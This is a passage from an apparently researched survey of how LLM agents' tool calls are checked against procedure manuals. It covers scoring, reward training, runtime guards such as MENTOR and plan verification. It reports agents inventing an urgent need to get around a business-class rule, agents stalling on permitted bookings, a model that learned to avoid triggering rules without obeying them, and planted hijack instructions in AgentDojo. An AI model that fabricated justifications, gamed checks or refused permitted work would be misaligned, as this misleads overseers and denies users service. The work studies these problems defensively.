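| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 99.8% | 62.2% | 76.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.2% | 68.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98.6% | 45.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 29.2% | 48.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
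| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6% | 15.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 11.9% | 24.9% | 86.4% | 68.1% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Most models had few problems with the sixth layer, arguments taken directly from the prompt. All seven models were weakest on the layer covering the order of the whole sequence.

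The correlation between compliance and correctness was only 0.60 across combinations of model and template. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but had a compliance score of only 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score but was right in less than half of its runs. This can happen because one miscalculated value can make the answer wrong while violating only a few low-weight constraints.

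### Are ordering errors rare or common?

Ordering errors account for 2% of the failed checks in *MANTRA*, while in *AgentLTL* they are every model's main weakness. The two studies used different models, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in what they count and what their tasks require.

The figures have different denominators. *MANTRA*'s 2% is a share of all failures, so if few checks concerned order, it would be low even for agents that often got the order wrong. *AgentLTL*'s percentages are pass rates for each kind of constraint.

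*MANTRA* and *AgentLTL* also count missing calls differently. If an agent never checks the inventory, *MANTRA* records a missing anchor instead of an ordering error, whereas *AgentLTL*'s ordering constraints fail when a tool they name is absent. Adding the missing anchors to *MANTRA*'s ordering errors gives 2,256 failed checks, or 21% of the total. About nine in ten of these are missing anchors.

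Agents also fail more often when a task requires a longer sequence of calls. *AgentLTL*'s sequence constraint requires the agent to make every call in the gold trace in order. An agent that gets each call right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 5-call sequence in 90% of runs but a 50-call sequence in only 36%. Most *MANTRA* tasks need only a few calls, and their ordering checks compare two calls at a time.

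Loops make the difference larger. *AgentLTL* can compare particular repetitions, such as the third call to one tool with the second call to another, so skipping a repetition changes the numbering of all later ones. *MANTRA*'s `precedes` passes if at least one pair of calls is in the right order.

None of this fully explains the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which satisfied 95% of the count constraints. If each run has one count constraint for each of the benchmark's eight tools, a 5% failure rate means an average of 0.4 failures per run, so at most 40% of runs had a wrong count. Yet about 85% of runs failed the sequence constraint. In many runs, then, the model must have called each tool the right number of times but in the wrong order.

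Parallel calls are the most likely reason. Many models can issue several calls in one step, and Elkoussy and Perez report that models often batched calls that the procedure listed one after another. They also mention "step-boundary ordering", which seems to mean that calls issued in the same step do not count as ordered. If so, an agent that sent all three numbers to `tool_b` at once in the task with 8, 2 and 46 would fail the sequence constraint, even though none of these calls depends on another.

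Elkoussy and Perez interpret batching as a shortcut, which it is when a later call needs an earlier result. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 96% of the constraints on exact arguments, many of which include values that earlier tools returned, and it could hardly have supplied those values before receiving them. Much of its low sequence score therefore probably comes from harmless reordering. Strict sequence scoring is necessary when a manual requires a safety check before each dose. For independent lookups, it would be better to require only the order that the data or the manual imposes.

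### Correct answers without evidence

Elkoussy and Perez also tested their grounding rule, under which every name in an answer must appear in something the agent has read. They chose 16 Python code repositories and had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten questions about each, asking where a function or class is defined. The agents could list directories and open files. With the ordinary prompt, the results were:

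| Model | Correct, grounded | Correct, not grounded | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers satisfied the rule. A stricter prompt raised the share of correct, grounded answers to at most 4.1% for any model.

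In one run, Qwen3.5-9B was asked where the plotting library matplotlib defines `print_progress`. It listed three directories, opened no files and named the library's main file. The function is in a helper script elsewhere. The rule rejected this guess, but it also rejects answers with plenty of evidence. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B read several files of another project and gave a long answer with 76 checkable names, 53 of which had appeared in the files it read. A single unsupported name is enough for an answer to fail, so some of the correct answers that failed may have been well researched but wordy.

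Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models answer from memory of their training data. If so, the models should do best on popular libraries. The paper's main text reports this pattern, but its detailed table and appendix report the reverse, with 52% correct answers on little-known repositories and 24% on popular ones. The appendix attributes the difference to popular libraries being larger, which makes functions harder to find. This explanation seems plausible, and it leaves little support for the idea that the models answer from memory.

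As a comparison, an LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) read each question, trace and answer and decided whether the trace supported every claim. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. Most of that agreement is what chance would produce, because both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%, so two unrelated verdicts with these rates would agree in

$$p_e=0.209\times0.064+0.791\times0.936\approx0.754$$

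of cases. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.776-0.754}{1-0.754}\approx0.09.$$

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient, but their own figures contradict this. The figures imply that about 2.5% of the answers passed both the rule and the judge, and that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. The two methods seem to measure different things, and without human labels we can't tell which is more accurate.

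### Training on the compliance score

The compliance score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the method adjusts it toward the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward for an attempt is

$$R=0.5\,C+0.25\,A+0.25\,e^{-d}.$$

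*C* is the compliance score. *A* is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. *d* is the edit distance between the attempt and the gold trace. A missing call, an extra call or a call to the wrong tool adds 1, and a call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. An attempt with one wrong argument and one extra call has *d* = 1.5, so the exponential is about 0.22.

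The training set had 300 short tasks of 3 to 8 calls, built from 15 simplified templates. Some tasks had an extra call at the start or the end to keep the model from memorizing fixed sequences.

| Test tasks | Number | Compliance, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new values | 83 | 0.564, 0.850 | 4.8%, 67.5% |
| Trained patterns with extra calls | 100 | 0.619, 0.769 | 12.0%, 46.0% |
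| Unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628, 0.803 | 7.7%, 46.2% |
| Unseen tool names | 39 | 0.647, 0.772 | 23.1%, 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562, 0.775 | 13.4%, 57.2% |

The model learned something more general than particular call sequences. On unseen patterns, correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 39, too large an increase to be chance. These patterns were a loop and a series of branches, though, and the training tasks contained shorter versions of both. The one benchmark template that explores a graph with tools absent from training is a harder test, and correct answers there rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because the model stopped cycling through tools without making progress.

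The compliance score's contribution to this is unclear, because correct answers and similarity to the gold trace made up half of the reward, and Elkoussy and Perez report no run without the compliance score. A company training an agent on its own manual would usually have no gold traces to compare against.

The model still failed on nested loops after training. It still got no correct answers on the template that combines them with branching, and Elkoussy and Perez suggest that it never came close enough for the reward to guide it. On a simpler nested loop from the training set, correct answers fell from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7. Elkoussy and Perez describe the earlier successes as nearly vacuous, with very short traces that happened to satisfy the constraints. This is hard to believe, since the model had found the right number six times with a compliance score of 0.956. Training more likely damaged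 an ability the model had, although seven tasks are too few to be sure.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) isolates the effect of the verdicts more carefully. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. For each group of tasks, software translated a one-page security policy into a gate, a program that denies forbidden calls. Yu had Qwen3-8B attempt the tasks, then trained it on pairs of its own runs to favour those that succeeded without a violation over those containing a call the gate would deny.

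On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the rejected runs were failures without any violation, the share fell only to 31.9%. When Yu picked failures without consulting the gate, 55% of them happened to contain violations, and the share fell to 20.2%. This is good evidence that the model learned to comply from the gate's verdicts themselves.

Training on the specific call that broke the rules may also help. Yu cut off each rejected run right after the denied call, so that the training signal fell on that call. The resulting model violated rules in 9.2% of runs, compared with 16.9% for a matching model trained on runs cut at a random point. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero.

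### Learning from a wrong specification

Elkoussy and Perez say they did not study how errors in the constraints affect training. Yu's results include an example of such an effect. The average success rate across all tasks that require a change, such as a booking or a payment, fell only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.1%. But in the one training run with separate figures for travel tasks, the success rate on those tasks fell from 64.3% to zero.

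An overly strict rule is a likely cause. In the travel policy, the translation software replaced a condition about unknown recipients with one that requires the user to have named the target of an action. A user who asks for the best-rated hotel in Paris expects the agent to find the name, so a guard enforcing this rule would block a legitimate booking. Someone can correct the rule the same day, but a model already trained on the guard's verdicts may stop trying to book, and correcting the rule does not restore the behaviour.

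A missing rule can also do harm. The published *MANTRA* task about Priya Nand's laptop requires a picker and delivery options but no inventory check. If a gold trace contained only those two calls, an agent that also checked the inventory would have *d* = 1 under *AgentLTL*'s reward and lose about 0.16 points. Training would then teach the agent to skip the inventory check, even though no rule forbids checking.

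Random errors are much less dangerous. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted verdicts. The best test score was 0.892 when 5% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones received the wrong verdict, and 0.869 when the rates were 30%. At 50%, where the verdict is a coin toss, it was 0.781. These are mostly single runs, but the pattern fits the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which depends on the quantity

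$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

FPR is the share of bad runs that the checker accepts, and FNR is the share of good runs that it rejects. When *J* is positive, good runs still receive higher rewards on average, and the errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. When *J* is negative, training favours bad runs.

A wrong specification makes the same error every time, so its effect on training depends on *J* in the situations where the rule is wrong. The airline formula that leaves out the insurance condition accepts both a refusal and a forbidden cancellation when an insured customer has simply changed their mind. *J* is zero there, so the rules don't train the agent to refuse. In the Lena Cross case, the checks reject the right medicine and accept "bed_rest", so *J* is negative and more training makes the agent worse at treating her.

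A check that every attempt fails does less damage under GRPO, because the deduction is the same for the whole group and cancels out, so the model learns nothing from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar loss of training signal in mathematics, where rigid rule-based checkers reject many correct answers.

An agent trained on a correct rule may learn to avoid triggering the rule instead of learning to do what it requires. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example in a small grid world. The agent must reach a goal and avoid holes, and if it enters a certain square, it must visit a reset square at some point afterward. It can comply by visiting the reset square or by never entering the square that triggers the requirement. Both routes take eight moves and earn the same reward, so neither the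 score nor the success rate distinguishes them.

Bacchiani's test replaces the event a rule requires with "false", which can never hold, and re-evaluates the successful runs. For the picker rule, $\mathbf{G}(\textit{assign}\to\mathbf{O}\,\textit{check})$, replacing *check* with "false" leaves $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{assign}$. A run that still passes never assigned a picker, so it provides no evidence that the agent has learned to check first. If most successful runs after training pass the altered rule, the agent may have learned to avoid assigning pickers.

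The choice of training tasks can reduce this risk. Yu finds that verdicts are most informative when a guarded action appears both in tasks where the policy permits it and in tasks where the policy forbids it. For the procurement manual, this means training on monitors that are in stock and monitors that are not, and rewarding the agent for completing the order when the manual requires it.

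## Checking tool calls before they run

A runtime guard can use the same rules that grade a finished run to stop bad calls during the run. It checks each call the agent proposes before the call reaches the tool, then either lets it run or blocks it and returns a message. A guard could stop the needless purchase order for Maya Torres's monitor before it reached the supplier. But a guard has only the trace so far, which is not enough to check every rule.

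### What an unfinished trace can settle

Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable during a run if some unfinished trace can settle that the agent has broken it. In runtime verification, such a beginning is known as a bad prefix. The prefix $\tau_{\text{pre}}$ is bad for a rule $\kappa$ if

$$\tau_{\text{pre}}\cdot\tau_{\text{ext}}\not\models\kappa\quad\text{for every continuation }\tau_{\text{ext}}.$$

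The dot joins the two parts of the trace, and the crossed-out symbol means "does not satisfy". The formula means that nothing the agent does later can repair the violation.

| Rule | When a guard can know that the agent has broken it |
|---|---|
| Never create a purchase order | When the agent proposes one |
| Check the inventory before assigning a picker | When the agent proposes a picker without an earlier check |
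| Consult the portal within three calls of the inventory check | After three calls without a visit to the portal |
| Assign exactly one picker | At the second assignment, or at the end if there was none |
| Get a picker assigned | Only at the end |

Elkoussy and Perez check pure obligations, like the last rule, only when they score the finished run. *MENTOR* blocks the closing call, `done`, until a picker is on the way, which at least stops the agent from ending the run too early.

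Testing each rule separately can also let through a call that makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules together. Suppose the procurement manual added that every visit to the legacy portal must lead to a purchase order. An agent that has just seen the monitor in stock now proposes to consult the portal. The call doesn't break the new rule, because an order could still follow. It doesn't break the ban on ordering stocked items either, because nobody has ordered anything. But after the call, the agent can't satisfy both rules, since one requires an order and the other forbids it. Anand and colleagues therefore have *MENTOR* check whether the agent could still finish without breaking any rule after the call.

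A guard must also run at the right moments. *MENTOR* checks every tool call, but many guards check only calls that change data. A theorem in *PolicyGuide* states that even a perfect guard with binding verdicts keeps every run compliant only if it acts before each event that could be the first to make a compliant ending impossible. Such an event can be a message, as when a telecom agent gives a customer repair instructions before diagnosing the fault. *PolicyGuide* reports that the share of ordered workflow requirements is 54% for the τ²-bench telecom policy, compared with 4.7% for airline and 3.6% for retail.

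### Who writes the rules and who applies them

In AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, people write rules in a dedicated language and an ordinary program applies them. Progent, by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, has an LLM write limits on tool calls and revise them during the run, while a program applies the current version. DynaGuard, by Monte Hoover and colleagues, uses a specially trained LLM to judge calls against the written policy. The table compares these guards with two others, largely as Anand and colleagues describe them:

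| Guard | Source of the rules | What decides | Use of earlier calls | Help after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, with optional help from an LLM | Program | Yes, including results | No alternative call |
| Progent | LLM, with changes during the run | Program | Not in the rules themselves | No alternative call |
| DynaGuard | The policy text | LLM | Executed calls, but not blocked ones | A reason |
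| *PolicyGuide* | LLM, checked by people | LLM | The whole conversation | The next step |
| *MENTOR* | LLM | Program, with labels from an LLM | Yes, including results | A specific call |

All five can take a call's arguments into account, but Progent's rules in these experiments checked only the arguments' types. The rule for travel class accepted "economy", "business" or "first" regardless of the circumstances.

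Other guards focus on part of the problem. Agent-C (Adharsh Kamath and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules about the order of tool calls and can intervene while the model is still writing a call. Cailin Winston, Claris Winston and René Just encode a policy's constraints for an SMT solver, which checks proposed calls against them. Nils Palumbo and colleagues track events across several agents and query them in Datalog, a logic-based database language. According to Anand and colleagues, all three rely on handwritten rules.

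Simple handwritten rules can help. *Reason Less, Verify More* uses small read-only programs called gates, which run just before certain tools and reject forbidden changes that the tools would otherwise accept, such as a different number of passengers on a booking. The gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, from 29.6% to 42.0% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, and the paper reports that the gain recurred in a separate set of 15 repetitions. The agent still failed more than half the time, since gates cannot find the right change for it.

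*PolicyGuide* focuses more on telling the agent what to do. Before deployment, an LLM turns the policy into a graph of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, another LLM, the verifier, starts from the last recorded step, decides which later steps the conversation has completed, and tells the agent the next one. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts (Pass^4) rose from 19% to 61% on telecom tasks and from 46% to 62% on airline tasks. On retail tasks it went from 60% to 61%, not a significant difference.

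*PolicyGuide* also tests the graph and the tracking separately. Giving the agent the graph without a separate verifier lowered Pass^4 on a set of 40 retail tasks from 58% to 35%. A verifier that worked from the policy text instead of the graph left it at 58%, while the full system reached 73%. So an agent may need a separate component to track its place in a procedure, even when it has the graph. The system cost about $0.40 per conversation. Its blocking is weak, because after stopping one unauthorized change it lets further changes through until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call succeeds.

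### A business trip under MENTOR

*MENTOR* aims to give similar guidance without using an LLM to judge each call. In Anand and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights on routes under 500 km, and restricts business class.

Before the agent acts, a labeler (an LLM that turns free text into values the rules can read) converts the request into an event:

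```
request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)
```

This event creates a duty to book the trip. Later, when a tool replies in prose, the labeler picks at most one label from a short list in the specification. Here, it labels the distance tool's reply "500 km or more".

The rest is a game between the agent and its environment, computed once per manual from the LTL rules. The agent moves by making a call, and the environment moves by returning a result. A position in the game stores only what the rules still require, so two histories that leave the same requirements share a position. The three formulas for bookings give these positions:

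| Position | Unsafe calls | Calls that make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
| Under 500 km | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| 500 km or more | `done` | `book_train`, `book_flight` |
| Booking confirmed | `book_flight`, if the route is short | `done` |

A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A call makes progress if it helps fulfil an open duty. *MENTOR* computes a strategy template, which only marks calls as unsafe or as making progress and leaves the agent free to make any other call. For example, an agent that already knows the distance may check it again, although this brings it no closer to a booking. Game theorists usually compute a strategy instead, which picks a move for each position.

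In the example, the agent first tries to book a train and then a flight. The guard blocks both calls because the distance is unknown, and each time suggests `check_distance` with the two cities filled in. The check returns 700 km, which moves the game to the position where either booking makes progress. A trip is still not guaranteed, because the booking tool might fail every time and a failed booking leaves the duty unmet.

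The agent next proposes a business-class flight. The template allows the call because a flight can come next, but it covers only the choice of tool. The request gave no urgent reason for business class, so the call violates the argument constraint and the guard blocks it. The guard then treats the arguments as unknowns and uses Z3 to look for values that satisfy the constraint and keep the same route. It advises the agent to book the same flight in economy. The constraint rules out only "business", so the specification must also limit the search to sensible values. Otherwise Z3 could return "first" or a meaningless word. The agent follows the advice, the airline confirms the booking, and `done` becomes available.

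### Advice as text and as token probabilities

*MENTOR* can deliver its verdicts as text, which works with any model. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the relevant sentence of the manual and a suggested call. When it permits a call that leaves duties open, the agent receives the tool's result, a list of those duties, and a call that would advance one of them.

Small models often ignore the message a guard returns when it blocks a call. In one *MANTRA* task, Llama 3.1 8B had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to give milk without checking what food was available. The guard blocked the call and suggested checking the inventory. Llama listened to the patient again, tried to speak to the head doctor, and then tried to give milk again. The run ended with the patient untreated.

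For models whose token probabilities are accessible, Anand and colleagues offer a stronger method. An LLM writes a tool call one token (word fragment) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The guard changes the probability $p(\tau)$ of a token $\tau$ to

$$\tilde p(\tau)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the token can lead only to unsafe calls,}\\ p(\tau)+\eta\,b_\tau & \text{if it continues a call that makes progress,}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

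and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength $\eta$ was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the agent does not make the suggested call.

Suppose the distance is unknown and the model gives a 70% probability to a token that starts a booking, 20% to one that starts `check_distance`, and 10% to one that starts some harmless call. The guard sets the booking token's probability to zero and raises the distance-check token's to 0.7. Rescaling then brings the distance check to 87.5%. If the agent makes the harmless call anyway and then faces the same choice, the counter is 2 and the probability of the distance check rises to about 92%.

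When two tools have similar names, the guard blocks only the part that makes a call unsafe. For example, once the agent knows that a route is short, `book_flight` is unsafe but `book_train` is not, so the guard allows the shared prefix `book_` and blocks only continuations that lead to "flight". The guard also handles each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of individually acceptable values can still appear, and the finished call must also pass the ordinary check. With this method, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese, and treated the patient.

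### How much MENTOR improved compliance

The proprietary agents received text advice only. In this table, the arrows run from no guard to *MENTOR*:

| Agent | Measure | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pass^5 | 62% → 77% | 49% → 63% | 21% → 40% | 34% → 61% |
| | Pass@1 | 72% → 82% | 71% → 77% | 39% → 53% | 47% → 65% |
| | Pass@5 | 81% → 85% | 95% → 86% | 61% → 63% | 73% → 70% |
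| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Pass^5 | 64% → 72% | 58% → 72% | 23% → 26% | 55% → 64% |
| | Pass@1 | 76% → 78% | 71% → 80% | 29% → 41% | 67% → 67% |
| | Pass@5 | 89% → 85% | 88% → 86% | 42% → 60% | 75% → 70% |

Standard errors for Pass^5 are mostly 5 to 8 points, so GPT-5.4 mini's gains on retail and airline tasks are clear, but several of Haiku's could be due to chance. On airline tasks, Haiku's average success rate did not change, but its runs became more alike: it succeeded in all five attempts on more tasks and in at least one attempt on fewer tasks. A guard that applies the same rules every time, including any wrong ones, would be expected to have this effect. On retail, the guard helped Haiku succeed on more tasks, but not reliably, so the rise in Pass^5 from 23% to 26% understates the benefit.

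For the open models, each cell lists three Pass^5 percentages: without a guard, with text advice, and with changed token probabilities. The bank and healthcare tasks come from SOPBench.

| Agent | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline | Bank | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 21 / 38 | 21 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 20 / 36 / 57 | 0 / 76 / 43 | 0 / 85 / 59 |
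| Qwen3-8B | 45 / 64 / 55 | 33 / 77 / 37 | 11 / 26 / 40 | 36 / 57 / 61 | 37 / 80 / 63 | 23 / 92 / 79 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60 / 70 / 66 | 53 / 65 / 58 | 21 / 39 / 18 | 52 / 64 / 55 | 82 / 90 / 84 | 87 / 92 / 90 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 51 / 77 / 57 | 23 / 79 / 65 | 16 / 25 / 25 | 34 / 66 / 50 | 33 / 80 / 67 | 15 / 82 / 74 |

Text advice worked better than changing the token probabilities for most of the stronger models. Changing the probabilities helped Llama on all four *MANTRA* manuals, including one where text advice lowered its performance. On the bank and healthcare tasks, text advice instead worked better for Llama, so Llama can follow written advice at least some of the time.

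The SOPBench results are the most convincing. The same research group used LLMs to translate the manual into both *MANTRA*'s checks and *MENTOR*'s rules, so the two could share a misreading of it. This is much less likely for SOPBench, because people outside the group wrote its grader. The gains on SOPBench were also larger, except for Qwen3.6, which had little room to improve.

The size of the gains on *MANTRA* is less certain because the unguarded scores vary between experiments. *MENTOR* reports two unguarded scores for Gemma 4 on Sneaky Sasquatch, and using the higher one would reduce the gain from 56 points to 37.

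Anand and colleagues also ran three rival guards on the *MANTRA* tasks. Averaged over the four manuals and four open models, agents complied on a single attempt 46% of the time without a guard, 51% with AgentSpec, 46% with Progent, 36% with DynaGuard, and 65% with *MENTOR*'s text advice. With Qwen3.6, however, AgentSpec beat *MENTOR*'s text advice by 84% to 79% on operations tasks and 51% to 49% on retail tasks. AgentSpec used rules from *MENTOR*'s own translation loop, so we can infer little from the comparison about how it would perform with rules written by an expert.

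In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, a rule also checked the arguments of each registration and blocked any whose values didn't match the earlier lookups. As a result, none of the successful runs with text advice registered a patient with the wrong values.

Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, which is true of the time per call, but guarded agents often make more calls. On the retail tasks, Qwen3.6 went from an average of 5.9 calls at 53 seconds each to 10.1 calls at 47 seconds each, which raised the total time from about five minutes to eight. Some of the extra time probably went into lookups that the agent should already have been making.

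### Agents that stall or invent a reason

Blocking tool calls can keep an agent from breaking rules but also stop it from completing permitted tasks. *PolicyGuide* tests the code guards by Zwerdling and colleagues on airline tasks. With these guards, GPT-5.4's average success rate rose from 87% to 97% on tasks that required a refusal, but fell from 43% to 21% on tasks that required a permitted change. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off between safety and task success in *The Verifier Tax*, and treat it as dependent on task length.

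Anand and colleagues found that stalling was the most common way for agents to fail under the rival guards. In one run, Gemma 4 had to book a flight from Raleigh to Boise. DynaGuard blocked its calls, including harmless searches, on the grounds that the user had not confirmed the action, although the policy requires confirmation only for changes to the booking database. Gemma repeated the same three lookups until it reached the 50-step limit. DynaGuard's judge is not shown the calls it has blocked, so it could not detect the loop and kept returning the same explanation.

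Guards can also keep blocking a call after it has become acceptable. The operations manual allows an agent to install software only after checks on its tier and vulnerabilities. Progent's rules do not refer to earlier results, so an LLM has to rewrite them after the checks. Across all the operations runs, only one blocked call was later allowed.

An agent can even use the explanation for a rejection to get around a rule. One *MANTRA* task asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, where the manual allows it only for an urgent business need. The booking tool itself rejects the request and mentions the missing need. Unguarded agents often then made one up. DynaGuard caught the invented need in ten runs and missed it in two. AgentSpec blocked the original request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight.

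*MENTOR* mostly avoided the problem by suggesting economy before the agent saw the tool's rejection. One agent still invented a need, but the guard blocked the call because the rule checks for the need in the user's request, which the agent cannot edit. Other guards should probably do the same and accept a justification only if it comes from a source the agent does not control.

### Warnings and forced stops

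Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of responding to a violation on their arithmetic workflows. Under "block-and-warn", the guard blocks the call and explains why, but if the agent repeats exactly the same call on its next turn, the call goes through. Under "soft-block", the third violation of the same constraint ends the run. The table gives the results without a guard, with block-and-warn, and with soft-block:

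| Model | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.94 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 0.89 / 0.72 | 83% / 77% / 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.88 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
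| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 0.87 / 0.53 | 56% / 79% / 33% |

Block-and-warn raised the compliance score of five of the seven models. The share of correct answers fell for five of the seven, although Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn improved accuracy for most models. Average accuracy rose by about two points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block stops a run after repeated violations, which removes the agent's chance to recover. It was the worst setting for three models by compliance score and for five by correct answers, while Elkoussy and Perez describe it as the worst for four.

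The warnings may have been too strict. More than 90% of the guard's interventions came from two types of constraint, which require a certain call or sequence of calls to appear somewhere in the trace. By the paper's definition, neither type has a bad prefix, because the agent can always make the required calls later. The guard must therefore have applied a stricter test, perhaps comparing each call with the next expected one. Such a guard would also block harmless reordering, which could explain why strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost so many correct answers.

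Agents repeated a blocked call in only 4% of interventions about arguments from the prompt and in about 1% or fewer of the others. However, they did not necessarily correct their mistakes, since any different call counts as following the guard. Gemma-4-26B-A4B seems to have moved from one blocked call to the next. It accounted for about 96,000 interventions in 360 runs and answered slightly fewer tasks correctly than without the guard.

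In real work, stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. If the guard ends the run after the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one, the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez note that the right response might be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person, depending on the task, but none of their settings can undo anything.

### What MENTOR does not control

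*MENTOR*'s program always returns the same result for the same facts, but an LLM supplies some of those facts. If the LLM mislabels "I'd love to get there soon" as an urgent reason, the guard can permit business class even though every step after the labeling is formally correct.

Whether the guard helps can depend on the labeler. On Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3-8B complied in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when gpt-4.1 was the labeler, and on 70% with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. With any of five open models that had no special training, it did so on only 2% to 7% of tasks. Without a guard, the same agent complied in all five attempts on 33% of tasks, so using the guard with one of those open models was much worse than using no guard. On retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

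Anand and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a labeler on about 10,000 labels, mostly from gpt-4.1. They tested it on manuals from a benchmark family left out of its training. It came close to gpt-4.1 on the operations manual and often did better on retail and airline tasks. It did worse on Sneaky Sasquatch, where Gemma 4's Pass^5 was 58% with Qwen3-4B and 79% with gpt-4.1. A company could therefore run the labeler on its own machines, but should test it on its own manual first. Using gpt-4.1 cost at most 1.2 cents per task, so price is not the main reason to switch.

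The guard also enforces obligations for only a limited time. In the *MANTRA* experiments, an agent could make 40 calls, and after 25 the guard stopped blocking `done` even if duties were still open. Some such limit is necessary, because a wrong rule or a broken tool could otherwise trap the agent. With this limit, *MENTOR* can block forbidden calls throughout a run but can only delay an agent that tries to stop before finishing its work. A company would probably want to alert a member of staff when the limit is reached.

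*MENTOR* also does not control the messages an agent sends to people, so an agent that has to book economy can still tell the traveller that the seat is in business class.

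## Verifying a whole plan before execution

A call that breaks no rule can still leave an agent unable to finish its task within the rules, as in the legacy portal example. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) quotes another example from the retail policy of τ²-bench, which lets an agent change the items in an order only once. If a customer wants to swap both a keyboard and a lamp, and the agent swaps the keyboard first, the order is no longer "pending" and the tools reject the swap of the lamp.

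Obligations cause a related problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no guard that decides on each call before it runs can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also stopping compliant agents. The agent may never confirm a payment that the guard allows, but blocking the payment also stops an agent that would have confirmed it.

Blocked agents may also try another forbidden action. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a customer-service study in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. These figures come from one study and may not hold elsewhere.

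If an agent writes its whole plan before it acts, a program can check all the steps together, including the ones that must come later. In *SOTERIA*, by He and colleagues, one LLM writes a plan, a verifier compares it with formal rules, and an LLM agent then carries it out under a runtime guard.

### A plan as a guarded transition system

*SOTERIA*'s plans are guarded transition systems, which are flowcharts with an exact meaning. The states are stages of a procedure, and a transition leads from one state to the next, usually by calling a tool. A transition can have a guard, which is a branch condition such as "the customer booked at most 24 hours ago".

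He and colleagues use the example of a customer who wants to cancel reservation RES123. In their simplified policy, the booking must be at most 24 hours old, and the agent must first verify that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The planner, an LLM, proposes this plan:

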